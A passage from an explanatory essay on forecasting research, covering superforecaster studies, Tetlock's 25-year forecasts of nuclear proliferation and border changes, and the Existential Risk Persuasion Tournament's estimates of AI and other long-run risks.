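Mellers, Baker and colleagues then combined each person's results into one score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. A combined score can correlate this strongly even when its parts are weakly related, because some of the noise in the parts cancels out. Correcting for the unreliability of the combined scores raised the correlations to 0.73 and 0.84 (the paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.82). The researchers suggest that good judgment may be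 more unitary than psychologists had supposed.

The corrected figures need more caution than the raw ones. They imply that the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.40 and 0.51. The researchers estimated reliability from how well the parts of the score agreed, but parts can disagree either because they are noisy or because they measure different abilities. The correction treats all of the disagreement as noise, so it assumes much of the unity that the researchers infer.

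The cause of the superforecasters' lead is also unclear. The forecasters were 37 years old on average and all had degrees, while the undergraduates averaged just under 20 and had none. Comparing superforecasters with regular forecasters mostly avoids these differences in age and education, but the two groups still differed in training and teamwork. Intelligence could also explain some of the lead, since in studies the paper cites it correlates modestly with both accurate forecasting and coherent reasoning.

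Whatever its source, the lead is in reasoning, which is only part of what forecasting in a new field requires. The engine problem gives the number of cracked parts and the device's error rate. Someone estimating whether a new drug will pass its trial has to find the equivalent numbers, decide which past drugs are comparable and judge whether the published results were reported honestly. Even someone excellent at combining numbers can start with the wrong ones. The second survey included statements about an HIV vaccine by 2030 and commercial trips to the moon by 2040, but respondents interpreted words like "likely" in those statements and never estimated how likely the events were.

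Some evidence suggests that coherent reasoning helps with real forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health, five times each. They give the number of people as 175 in one place and 75 in another. Scores on an 18-item coherence test correlated with accuracy at 0.50, which is high for a test that people can take before any of the events has happened. Mellers, Baker and colleagues also cite studies in which giving more weight to coherent people's forecasts made a group's combined forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average. The correlation of 0.50 rests on only 11 events and pools the three fields, so coherence could have helped much more in one field than in another.

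### Generalists and specialists

People are usually interested in transfer because they hope a good generalist can replace a specialist, or even beat one. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* finds strong evidence for two weaker claims, that top forecasters beat the public and that they beat simple statistical models, but surprisingly little robust evidence that they beat domain experts.

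The comparison with US intelligence analysts can't fill that gap. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has acknowledged that it has no data comparing individuals. It is also unclear whether the analysts were acting as specialists, because they chose which questions to trade on and could choose ones outside their expertise, as when an expert on the Horn of Africa trades on the rouble.

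A later version of the review, *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*, from the American think tank the Institute for Progress, is a little more favourable. It concludes that generalist forecasters can outperform experts, but that more research is needed on how large their advantage is and in which fields they have it. It recommends combining the two, on the grounds that using several sources tends to produce better decisions. That seems sensible for a government with the money to consult both, but it doesn't help someone who must choose between conflicting advice from a generalist and a specialist.

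Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which physicians predicted whether treatments would prove effective in clinical trials. Those working on a trial were slightly less accurate about it than independent observers, though the correlation was only 0.09 and could be due to chance. Investigators presumably know more about their own trial than outsiders do, but they also have more reason to hope it succeeds, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

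Prestige was no better a guide to accuracy in the same study, which found no correlation between accuracy and the h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. A similar study in the life sciences found a small advantage for researchers with a higher h-index (0.15), and found that more confident people made worse predictions (0.20). These results suggest that extra prestige adds little accuracy among people who already know the field. They do not show that medical knowledge is useless for predicting trials, because comparing h-indices leaves out almost everyone who knows no medicine, and this range restriction will hide much of the value of basic knowledge.

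The Good Judgment Project data show much the same thing. The project asked forecasters to rate their own expertise from 1 to 5. In the sample of 515 people that Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed, these ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with accuracy, so picking the people with the highest ratings would not have improved accuracy. Having an advanced degree had a correlation of 0.01 with accuracy. The self-ratings were extremely stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between random halves of the questions, so they seem to reflect how expert people generally feel. Each person may still forecast better on the subjects she knows best, because these correlations compare people's averages and would miss that.

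Generalists can also do worse than specialists. In a later tournament on existential risk, participants underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Where experts learn to predict well

Weather forecasters and bridge players are among the specialists who predict well in their own work. In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that this kind of skill requires an environment regular enough for the same signs to keep preceding the same outcomes, and repeated chances to learn those signs from clear feedback.

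Weather and bridge meet both conditions. Someone who makes a daily rain forecast can check 365 forecasts a year, most of them within a day. Bridge players always use the same 52 cards and find out within minutes whether they judged a hand correctly. Participants in the Good Judgment Project typically waited months for a question to close.

Professional experience helps much less where feedback is poor. Mellers, Baker and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases, without knowing that five appeared twice. On 13% of the repeats, a doctor's two estimates for the same patient differed by more than 20 percentage points, so at least one of them must have been inaccurate. Mellers, Stone and colleagues mention another study in which the wording of a risky choice swayed intelligence analysts more than college students,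 perhaps because the analysts had picked up bad habits at work. In Tetlock's 2005 study, the more often governments, companies and journalists consulted an expert, the more overconfident that expert tended to be, with a correlation of 0.33.

Differences in forecasting skill between people in the world politics tournament were consistent over two years. Mellers, Stone and colleagues had been unsure beforehand whether anyone could develop the skill at all. They list the features that researchers associate with poor expert performance, and the tournament had most of them: changing conditions, slow feedback, no tested decision aids and a reliance on subjective judgment.

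Kahneman and Klein's conditions can still explain much of this if people in the tournament mainly learned how to handle probabilities. A forecaster who keeps seeing deadlines pass without incident learns to lower her estimates, whether the deadline concerns a treaty or a coup, so feedback on one subject improves her forecasts on another. Mellers, Baker and colleagues also credit superforecasters with scope sensitivity, which means adjusting a probability properly when the period, region or quantity in a question changes. This skill should be useful in nearly any field.

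On this account, superforecasters who move to a new field bring their general habits but lack the background knowledge that specialists take for granted. An epidemiologist knows that reported cases lag behind infections. A newcomer who doesn't know this will misread the latest figures, even if she is careful with probabilities. Generalists should therefore do worst against specialists who have had years of rapid feedback, such as meteorologists, and best against those who have had little feedback and have grown overconfident. No one has tested this by comparing the same forecasters across fields, so it remains a prediction.

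### Whether training carries over

If general habits are what transfers, they should be teachable without reference to any particular subject. The project's training in probability did roughly this. According to Mellers, Stone and colleagues, it taught people to look for comparable past cases and historical trends, average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed and beware of wishful thinking. The people who got the training were somewhat more accurate on a wide range of later questions, which suggests that its lessons applied to subjects it had not covered. Other researchers have since reanalysed the data with controls for further variables and disputed how large the benefit was.

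In a second case, IARPA's follow-up tournament let some forecasters choose whether to review training materials. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that those who completed the training were more accurate by 0.42 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average person who took the training would do better than about two-thirds of those who skipped it. People who volunteer for training may well be more diligent to begin with, but Atanasov and the other researchers who ran the study used further experimental data to argue that most of the difference came from the training itself.

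Neither result isolates calibration, because the accuracy scores combine it with discrimination. Trained people may have become better at judging their own uncertainty, or just better at finding relevant precedents. Better judgment of their own uncertainty would let them make cautious forecasts in any field, including unfamiliar ones, but skill at finding precedents would help only in fields that have some.

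## Forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes, checked after 25 years

The Good Judgment Project's questions usually closed within a few months, so its results don't measure how well people predict events decades away. Tetlock had already collected some longer-range forecasts. In the mid-1980s he began asking professional political and economic analysts to predict events both in and outside their own fields. They made roughly 28,000 predictions, according to Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, and he published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. A few of the questions were about events 25 years ahead, and the last of those came due only in 2022.

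### The 2005 study

According to Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the typical expert had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. Questions usually had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the three. On average, they did only slightly better than if they had given every outcome a one-third chance. Simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue did better than the experts, and statistical models did much better. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a result that popular accounts seldom mention.

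Experts did little better inside their fields than outside them, and how they thought mattered more. Tetlock called those who fitted everything into one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination, and the hedgehogs' longer-range forecasts were worse than random guessing. When an outcome surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs only 19%. But foxes could also find too many scenarios likely. When Tetlock asked experts to split the possible futures of Canada into detailed scenarios, the foxes' probabilities added up to 209% instead of 100%.

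Accuracy declined toward chance as the horizon lengthened. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains that "short-term" in Tetlock's book meant one or two years and "long-term" usually meant three to five. He found the drop over that range smaller than he had expected from hearing others describe it. In his 2015 talk, Tetlock said that five years out it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than random guessing, and that those who did still couldn't beat simple extrapolation.

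These results depend on which questions were asked. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions experts would find too easy, which hid much of what they know. That could explain why the experts barely beat chance, but not why simple extrapolation beat them on the same questions.

### Bombs and borders

Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly for the 25-year forecasts, to give people a fair chance of success. In 1988 he asked 13 people about 21 potential nuclear powers, counting "any terrorist group" as one. In 1997 he asked 34 people about a similar list of 21 and about 40 borders and secessionist movements. They gave the probability of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years. A country counted as a new nuclear power if it officially declared that it had the bomb and had carried out a verifiable test. Most people spent about an hour on the nuclear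 questions and slightly longer on the borders.

Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2024. They had no test of the forecasters' knowledge, so they identified experts by what people reported about their own careers. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation experts. Nine of the 34 counted as border experts. The rest were well-educated generalists.

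The table gives average Brier scores on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1, not the Good Judgment Project's scale from 0 to 2. The base-rate forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Subject and horizon | No-change forecast | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
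| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. Most of the experts' lead came from discrimination. At 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. When experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, about half as often as non-experts (45%). This runs against the researchers' worry that experts might exaggerate the danger they study because doing so makes their work look important.

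In 1997, one forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them. The forecaster saw South Asia and North Korea as exceptions, because sanctions couldn't overcome nationalist feeling there. The forecaster expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and North Korea to take 5 to 10 years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea held its first test in 2006.

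Border experts had no such advantage. They averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave changes that happened within 25 years an average probability of 37%, compared with 41% from non-experts. Both groups still beat the no-change forecast at every horizon, so non-experts also knew something useful about borders.

Forecasters' errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation, by 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. Because both rates are rounded, the true ratio could be between about 1.8 and 3.7. Between 5 and 25 years, the base-rate forecast's error rose by 0.08 on both subjects, so the difference doesn't seem to come from borders becoming harder to predict as more of them changed. On borders, forecasters' errors were about a third smaller than the base-rate forecast's at 5 years, but only about an eighth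 smaller at 25.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts understand the engineering needed for a bomb much better than the causes of secession. They also think a few questions could reproduce most of the experts' proliferation forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether alliances or outside pressure could persuade it to stop. If so, the experts' advantage lay in knowing which facts mattered, and an outsider with a good checklist might have matched them. Frequent feedback, which helps weather forecasters, can't explain the proliferation experts' success, because years may pass between one new nuclear power and the next.

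### How risk adds up over time

A forecast for 25 years also tests whether people can turn a short-term risk into a long-term one. Suppose an event has a probability *f* of happening in each period, whatever happened before. The chance of getting through one period without it is 1 − *f*, and the chance of getting through *T* periods is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

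cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high. Some people average them instead and get 1%, which is an even larger error.

The researchers put each person's five-year forecast into the formula as *f* and compared the results with that person's later forecasts. Someone who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for 10 years (two periods) and 67% for 25 years (five periods). Forecasts of 50% and 80% would be too high by 14 and 13 percentage points. On average, people's later forecasts differed from the formula by 8 points and from simple addition by 10. The formula fit most people's forecasts better than addition did, but not very closely.

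The comparison is weaker than it looks, because 65% of the judgments in the study were zero. If someone's first forecast is zero, the formula and simple addition both give zero for every longer period, so researchers can't tell from her answers which one she was using. The answer scale made this worse, because it moved in steps of 10 points and the instructions told people to round any probability closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. Suppose a perfectly logical forecaster sees a 2% chance every five years. Her true probabilities are 2%, 4% and 9.6%, so she writes 0, 0 and 10%, and the researchers' method counts her last answer as a 10-point mistake.

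Most people whose shortest-range forecast was 10% or more raised their longer-range forecasts by less than the formula requires. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that they anchored on their first answers and adjusted too little. That is plausible, but a slow rise can also be rational. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 20% chance that a country has already built a secret bomb and will test it within five years, and be sure that if it hasn't built one, it never will. She should then forecast 20% for 5, 10 and 25 years. The formula applies only if a period without the event doesn't change the estimated risk for the next period, and in real politics it often changes that estimate a lot.

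Tetlock and colleagues also credit the proliferation experts with better logic, because their later forecasts were closest to the formula. But in a regression covering both subjects, expertise was not reliably associated with closeness to the formula (p = 0.31). Better logic also doesn't always produce better forecasts, since someone who starts far too high at 50% may end up more accurate if she raises her forecast too slowly. The study gives better evidence that experts picked the right countries than that they reasoned better about time.

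### How much of this was foresight about the distant future?

Of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so the three countries count as five events among 42 forecasting questions. These events weren't independent, since Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's. There were arguably just two episodes to predict, one in South Asia and one in North Korea.

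Four of these five events also came within 10 years of the forecasts. India and Pakistan tested 10 years after the 1988 survey. After the 1997 survey, Pakistan tested a year later and North Korea in the ninth year. Only North Korea's test, for the people surveyed in 1988, came more than 10 years after the forecasts. So the evidence that anyone could identify a new nuclear power more than a decade ahead comes from 13 people, four of them experts, answering a question about one country. Experts were also better at avoiding false alarms in the other 25-year forecasts, but recognising that Sweden won't build a bomb is a much smaller achievement than foreseeing North Korea's test.

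The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The main test compares the two groups' scores on 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as if they were independent, although six of them come from Pakistan alone. The experts' lead is probably real, but it is less certain than the reported p-value below 0.001 implies.

The averages and spreads that the researchers report imply that about three-fifths of the experts' lead comes from the three countries that went nuclear. The rest comes from experts giving lower probabilities to countries that never tested a bomb.

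The experts' lead over the generalists also does not seem to come only from easy questions. Tetlock and colleagues found that the experts still did better when only the three countries that went nuclear counted as hard cases. This check alone proves little, since an alarmist who gave every country a 90% chance would also do very well on it. The experts also kept their lead when the hard cases also included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, none of which declared itself a nuclear power, and this is stronger evidence. Treating Iran as if it had got the bomb between 2008 and 2022 slightly increased their lead. But a nuclear war in the same period would have erased their lead on a separate set of nuclear-war questions.

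The zeros affect the test of logic more than the Brier scores. Writing 0 instead of 3% for something that doesn't happen improves a score by less than 0.001. But with so many answers rounded to zero, the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one. The forecasters showed skill at ranking countries by how likely they were to change, which is useful for deciding where to send inspectors but much less useful for deciding whether a small risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

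### Expertise is not a track record

The proliferation result, if sound, shows that people who had studied a subject predicted it better than people who hadn't. An employer choosing a forecaster would want to know whether people with a good record on short-term questions go on to make good long-term forecasts. The paper doesn't report the correlation between individuals' accuracy at 5 years and at 25, so the result doesn't show this.

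The researchers note that the group that was more accurate early on also lost accuracy more slowly. This is encouraging, but it compares a handful of groups, not individuals. The best direct evidence about individuals is still the 2005 study's correlation of 0.53 between calibration on short-term and longer-term questions. "Longer-term" usually meant three to five years, so the correlation provides little evidence about 25-year forecasts.

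Calculating the missing correlation wouldn't settle the matter, because every forecast covers the whole period from the start. Someone who in 1997 gave Pakistan a high probability of becoming a nuclear power within 5 years had to give it at least as high a probability within 25, so she scored well at both horizons for one correct forecast about 1998. A fair test would score each person's short-term forecasts on the first five years and their long-term forecasts only on later changes. For proliferation, the 1997 survey has no new nuclear powers after the tenth year. There is more data on borders, where four of the nine changes came after that point, but nine experts and 25 other people would still give a very rough answer.

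Consulting many forecasters reduces the need to know who will be best. The average of people's forecasts was more accurate than most of the individuals, and averaging helped most at 25 years. A more complicated method, designed to combine the different information that forecasters hold, did best at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly better at 25. One explanation is that people had useful private knowledge about the next decade, while their disagreements about the more distant future were mostly random error.

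### Sceptics and optimists

Tetlock and colleagues present their results as part of a dispute between radical sceptics, who think long-range political forecasting is futile, and moderate optimists, whom they call meliorists. In *Why prediction is pointless*, Collins (2016) draws on Tetlock's book to explain that scepticism rests on two beliefs, that the world itself is unpredictable and that the human mind is limited.

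Sceptics mainly argue that tiny events can send history in a new direction. They say nobody can detect most of these events in time, or tell whether a society will return to its old path after a shock or move further away. On this view, the proliferation experts were lucky that their opinions suited the years after 1988. Sceptics can add that the researchers picked slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period and still found no benefit from expertise on borders, the subject of nearly half the questions.

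Optimists reply that many political systems resist small shocks. A country that gives up its weapons programme and joins an alliance has lasting reasons not to start again, so it may stay predictable for decades. They expect only some subjects to be predictable, and think research can find out which. They explain the border result by saying that the science of secession is less developed, or that experts need more time than a survey allows. The second explanation is weak, because the non-experts had to hurry too.

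Both sides can explain almost any result in this way. Optimists could have blamed small samples and poor training if experts had failed on everything, and sceptics could have called the questions easy if experts had always succeeded. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want each side to say in advance what it expects and how far it would change its mind. They suggest bets on the effect size of expertise, which is the experts' average lead divided by the standard deviation of that lead across questions. Sceptics might expect an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and optimists might expect 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

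The proliferation experts' effect size was 0.40, but this estimate is far from exact. If the optimists' and sceptics' predictions both follow bell curves, and the 126 overlapping comparisons carry only as much information as 16 independent ones, the result is about twice as likely on the optimists' view as on the sceptics'. If 0.40 were exact, it would be about 800 times as likely, which would settle the argument about proliferation. A similar calculation for borders cancels most of the twofold advantage, so a sceptic who accepted these assumptions should become only slightly less sceptical.

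A better study would let sceptics choose some of the questions and optimists choose others, so that neither side could call the test unfair. The researchers would penalise optimists who deny that slow-moving questions helped the forecasters, and sceptics who still call the questions easy after experts do well on the hard ones. Both sides would also have to agree on a benchmark. The paper extends its accuracy curves to 100 years and finds that proliferation experts would still beat someone who always says 50%. That shouldn't impress a sceptic, because each curve rests on only three time horizons, and always predicting no change also easily beats 50% when few countries go nuclear.

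Such a study would take another 25 years to finish. For faster results, Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing people on simulated battlefields and financial markets, where researchers can rerun the same history many times and know the true probabilities. Researchers would then have to show that skill in a simulation carries over to real politics.

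## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk

The 25-year study of proliferation and borders left open whether people with good short-run records also judge the distant future well. In 2022 Tetlock and other researchers began a study that may eventually answer this. They asked superforecasters and experts questions about threats to humanity, with dates ranging from 2024 to 2100. They have since scored the first answers and compared each person's accuracy with their view of the dangers this century.

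### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists work on preventing human extinction, so the experts may have been more worried about it than most of their colleagues.

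*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated and forecast again. There were 59 main questions, which the institute later counted as 172, presumably because many covered several dates. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

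The organisers paid forecasters for accuracy on the nearer questions. They couldn't do this for the distant ones, because a forecast made in 2022 about 2100 resolves too late to reward the forecaster, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For those questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. They also paid for arguments that persuaded others.

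### An eightfold disagreement about AI

Under the tournament's rules, a catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction was a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives each group's median estimate for all causes combined, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives those for AI. In the last two rows, "experts" means specialists in that particular risk.

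| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. The ratio between their estimates was almost as large for extinction through nuclear war, where the experts' figure was more than seven times the superforecasters'. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile humanity is in general.

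Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially moved the other. Fatigue may be part of the reason. According to one reader of the full results, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants complained that the two sides met only after months of work and that there were too many questions to discuss properly. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that many of the others suspected recent progress was hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post that quotes him at length, also relays his impression that none of the experts he met knew much about machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction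 of the participants.

The groups expected powerful AI at different times, but this explains only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio fell from about nine to six. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what such AI would do once it existed, and answering questions about the speed of technical progress can't settle that.

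Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when there is little risk of being proved wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding has another possible explanation. Someone who believes AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses human abilities has no reason to expect anything unusual before then. The lack of feedback also meant that the sceptics' low estimates were just as unlikely to be proved wrong.

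The Forecasting Research Institute later tried to narrow the gap with a smaller group. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups had thought hard about the question, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

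### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

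Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of this lead must reflect effort, because few survey respondents will spend dozens of hours on their answers.

Individually, the 169 carefully chosen participants did not beat a no-change forecast or an extrapolation of the current trend. These simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and none that it beat extrapolation.

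The simple rules are much less useful for the questions that motivated the tournament. A forecast that humanity will survive the year has been right every year so far, and would be wrong only in the year humanity went extinct. Beating such a rule on short-run questions therefore does not test whether someone can recognise a real threat.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate

The groups' overall scores were equal, but their forecasts contained large errors in particular subjects. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on four measures of AI progress. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The last row is about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

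| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are treated as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' probabilities have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' have a score of 0.58. The experts were more accurate, but both groups did worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

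Forecasts of what companies would spend on AI were also too low. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023, with more than a year to go, that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost $63 million to train, according to a leak. One argument for low figures during the tournament was that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years.

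Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000, which is 60 times the actual amount.

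The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on all of these questions. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so their better AI forecasts may not have come from understanding AI better. People may choose fields that they believe are about to advance, in which case specialists' forecasts will look good whenever their field advances quickly. We can't tell from the tournament whether this or real insight explains the result, partly because it had only 9 climate experts, compared with 32 AI experts.

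### Short-run accuracy and views of 2100

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views about 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament's results weaken a common argument that low estimates of AI risk deserve more trust because people with excellent forecasting records hold them. The two groups were equally accurate on short-run questions, yet their estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differed eightfold. More accurate individuals didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts did give lower estimates of risk, but that is a different skill from predicting events.

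Skilled forecasters outside the tournament disagreed with its superforecasters as well. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 30% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The two AI questions differ, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but this difference can hardly explain such a large gap.

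The result is a correlation between short-run accuracy and opinions about long-run risk, because nobody knows the outcomes for 2100 yet. It therefore doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for judging long-run risk. The correlation would be near zero even if skill transferred very well, provided that less skilled people erred in both directions. Suppose the evidence available in 2022 supported a 1% risk. The best forecasters might all give estimates near 1%, while the worst were split between 0.1% and 10%. Short-run accuracy would then have no correlation with the size of the estimate, although the best forecasters would be much closer to the truth. Researchers could detect this by checking whether accurate people agree with one another more than inaccurate people do, which a correlation or a comparison of medians doesn't measure.

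The participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the two groups hardly differed in their forecasts of what would happen by 2024, their accuracy could hardly differ either, so a near-zero correlation between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk was likely from the start.

Noise weakens the result further. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between risk estimates and underlying skill could be as high as 0.2. The organisers had also chosen nearly everyone for skill or knowledge, and this narrower range of ability may hide a stronger correlation. But the data seem to rule out a strong tendency for the better forecasters in this group to give either higher or lower risk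 estimates.

These opinions may also be less firm than they look. When the researchers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The question format presumably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody has measured how much less. If much of the variation in people's answers comes from how they translate a vague feeling into a number, no test of forecasting skill will correlate strongly with those answers.

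### What the questions for 2030 will add

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then compare the same people's accuracy over about two years and about eight, and check whether those who do well at the longer horizon hold different views about existential risk. This would be the first good evidence on individuals' accuracy beyond the three to five years that Tetlock's 2005 study covered.

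Many questions cover the same quantity in both 2024 and 2030, such as the price of hydrogen, so the two sets of scores will overlap, as with the 5-year and 25-year forecasts of proliferation. Scoring people on the change they predicted between the two dates would be a fairer test.

Some of the 2030 questions do separate the two groups. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, that would be substantial evidence for the experts' view, since they thought it nine times as likely, but if he doesn't, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

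This imbalance also affects the results so far. A question about when something will first happen can resolve early only if it happens early. The olympiad question entered the 2025 scoring because AI had already succeeded. If progress had been slow, people who expected a gold medal in the 2040s could not yet have been scored as correct. Early results on AI will therefore tend to overstate the accuracy of those who expected rapid progress, at least until deadlines begin to pass.

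In 2030, the outcomes of most questions about disaster will reveal very little about forecasters' accuracy. Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction before then at 0.0001%, but humanity's survival would also be consistent with an estimate a thousand times higher.

### Later forecasts of AI

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, but its participants already had reason to expect surprises from AI. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of several AI benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters predicted that the best model would solve 12.7% of the MATH problems by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far out in the upper tail of their predictions. The tournament's participants also underestimated progress on MATH,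 although the earlier error became known while they were still revising their forecasts.

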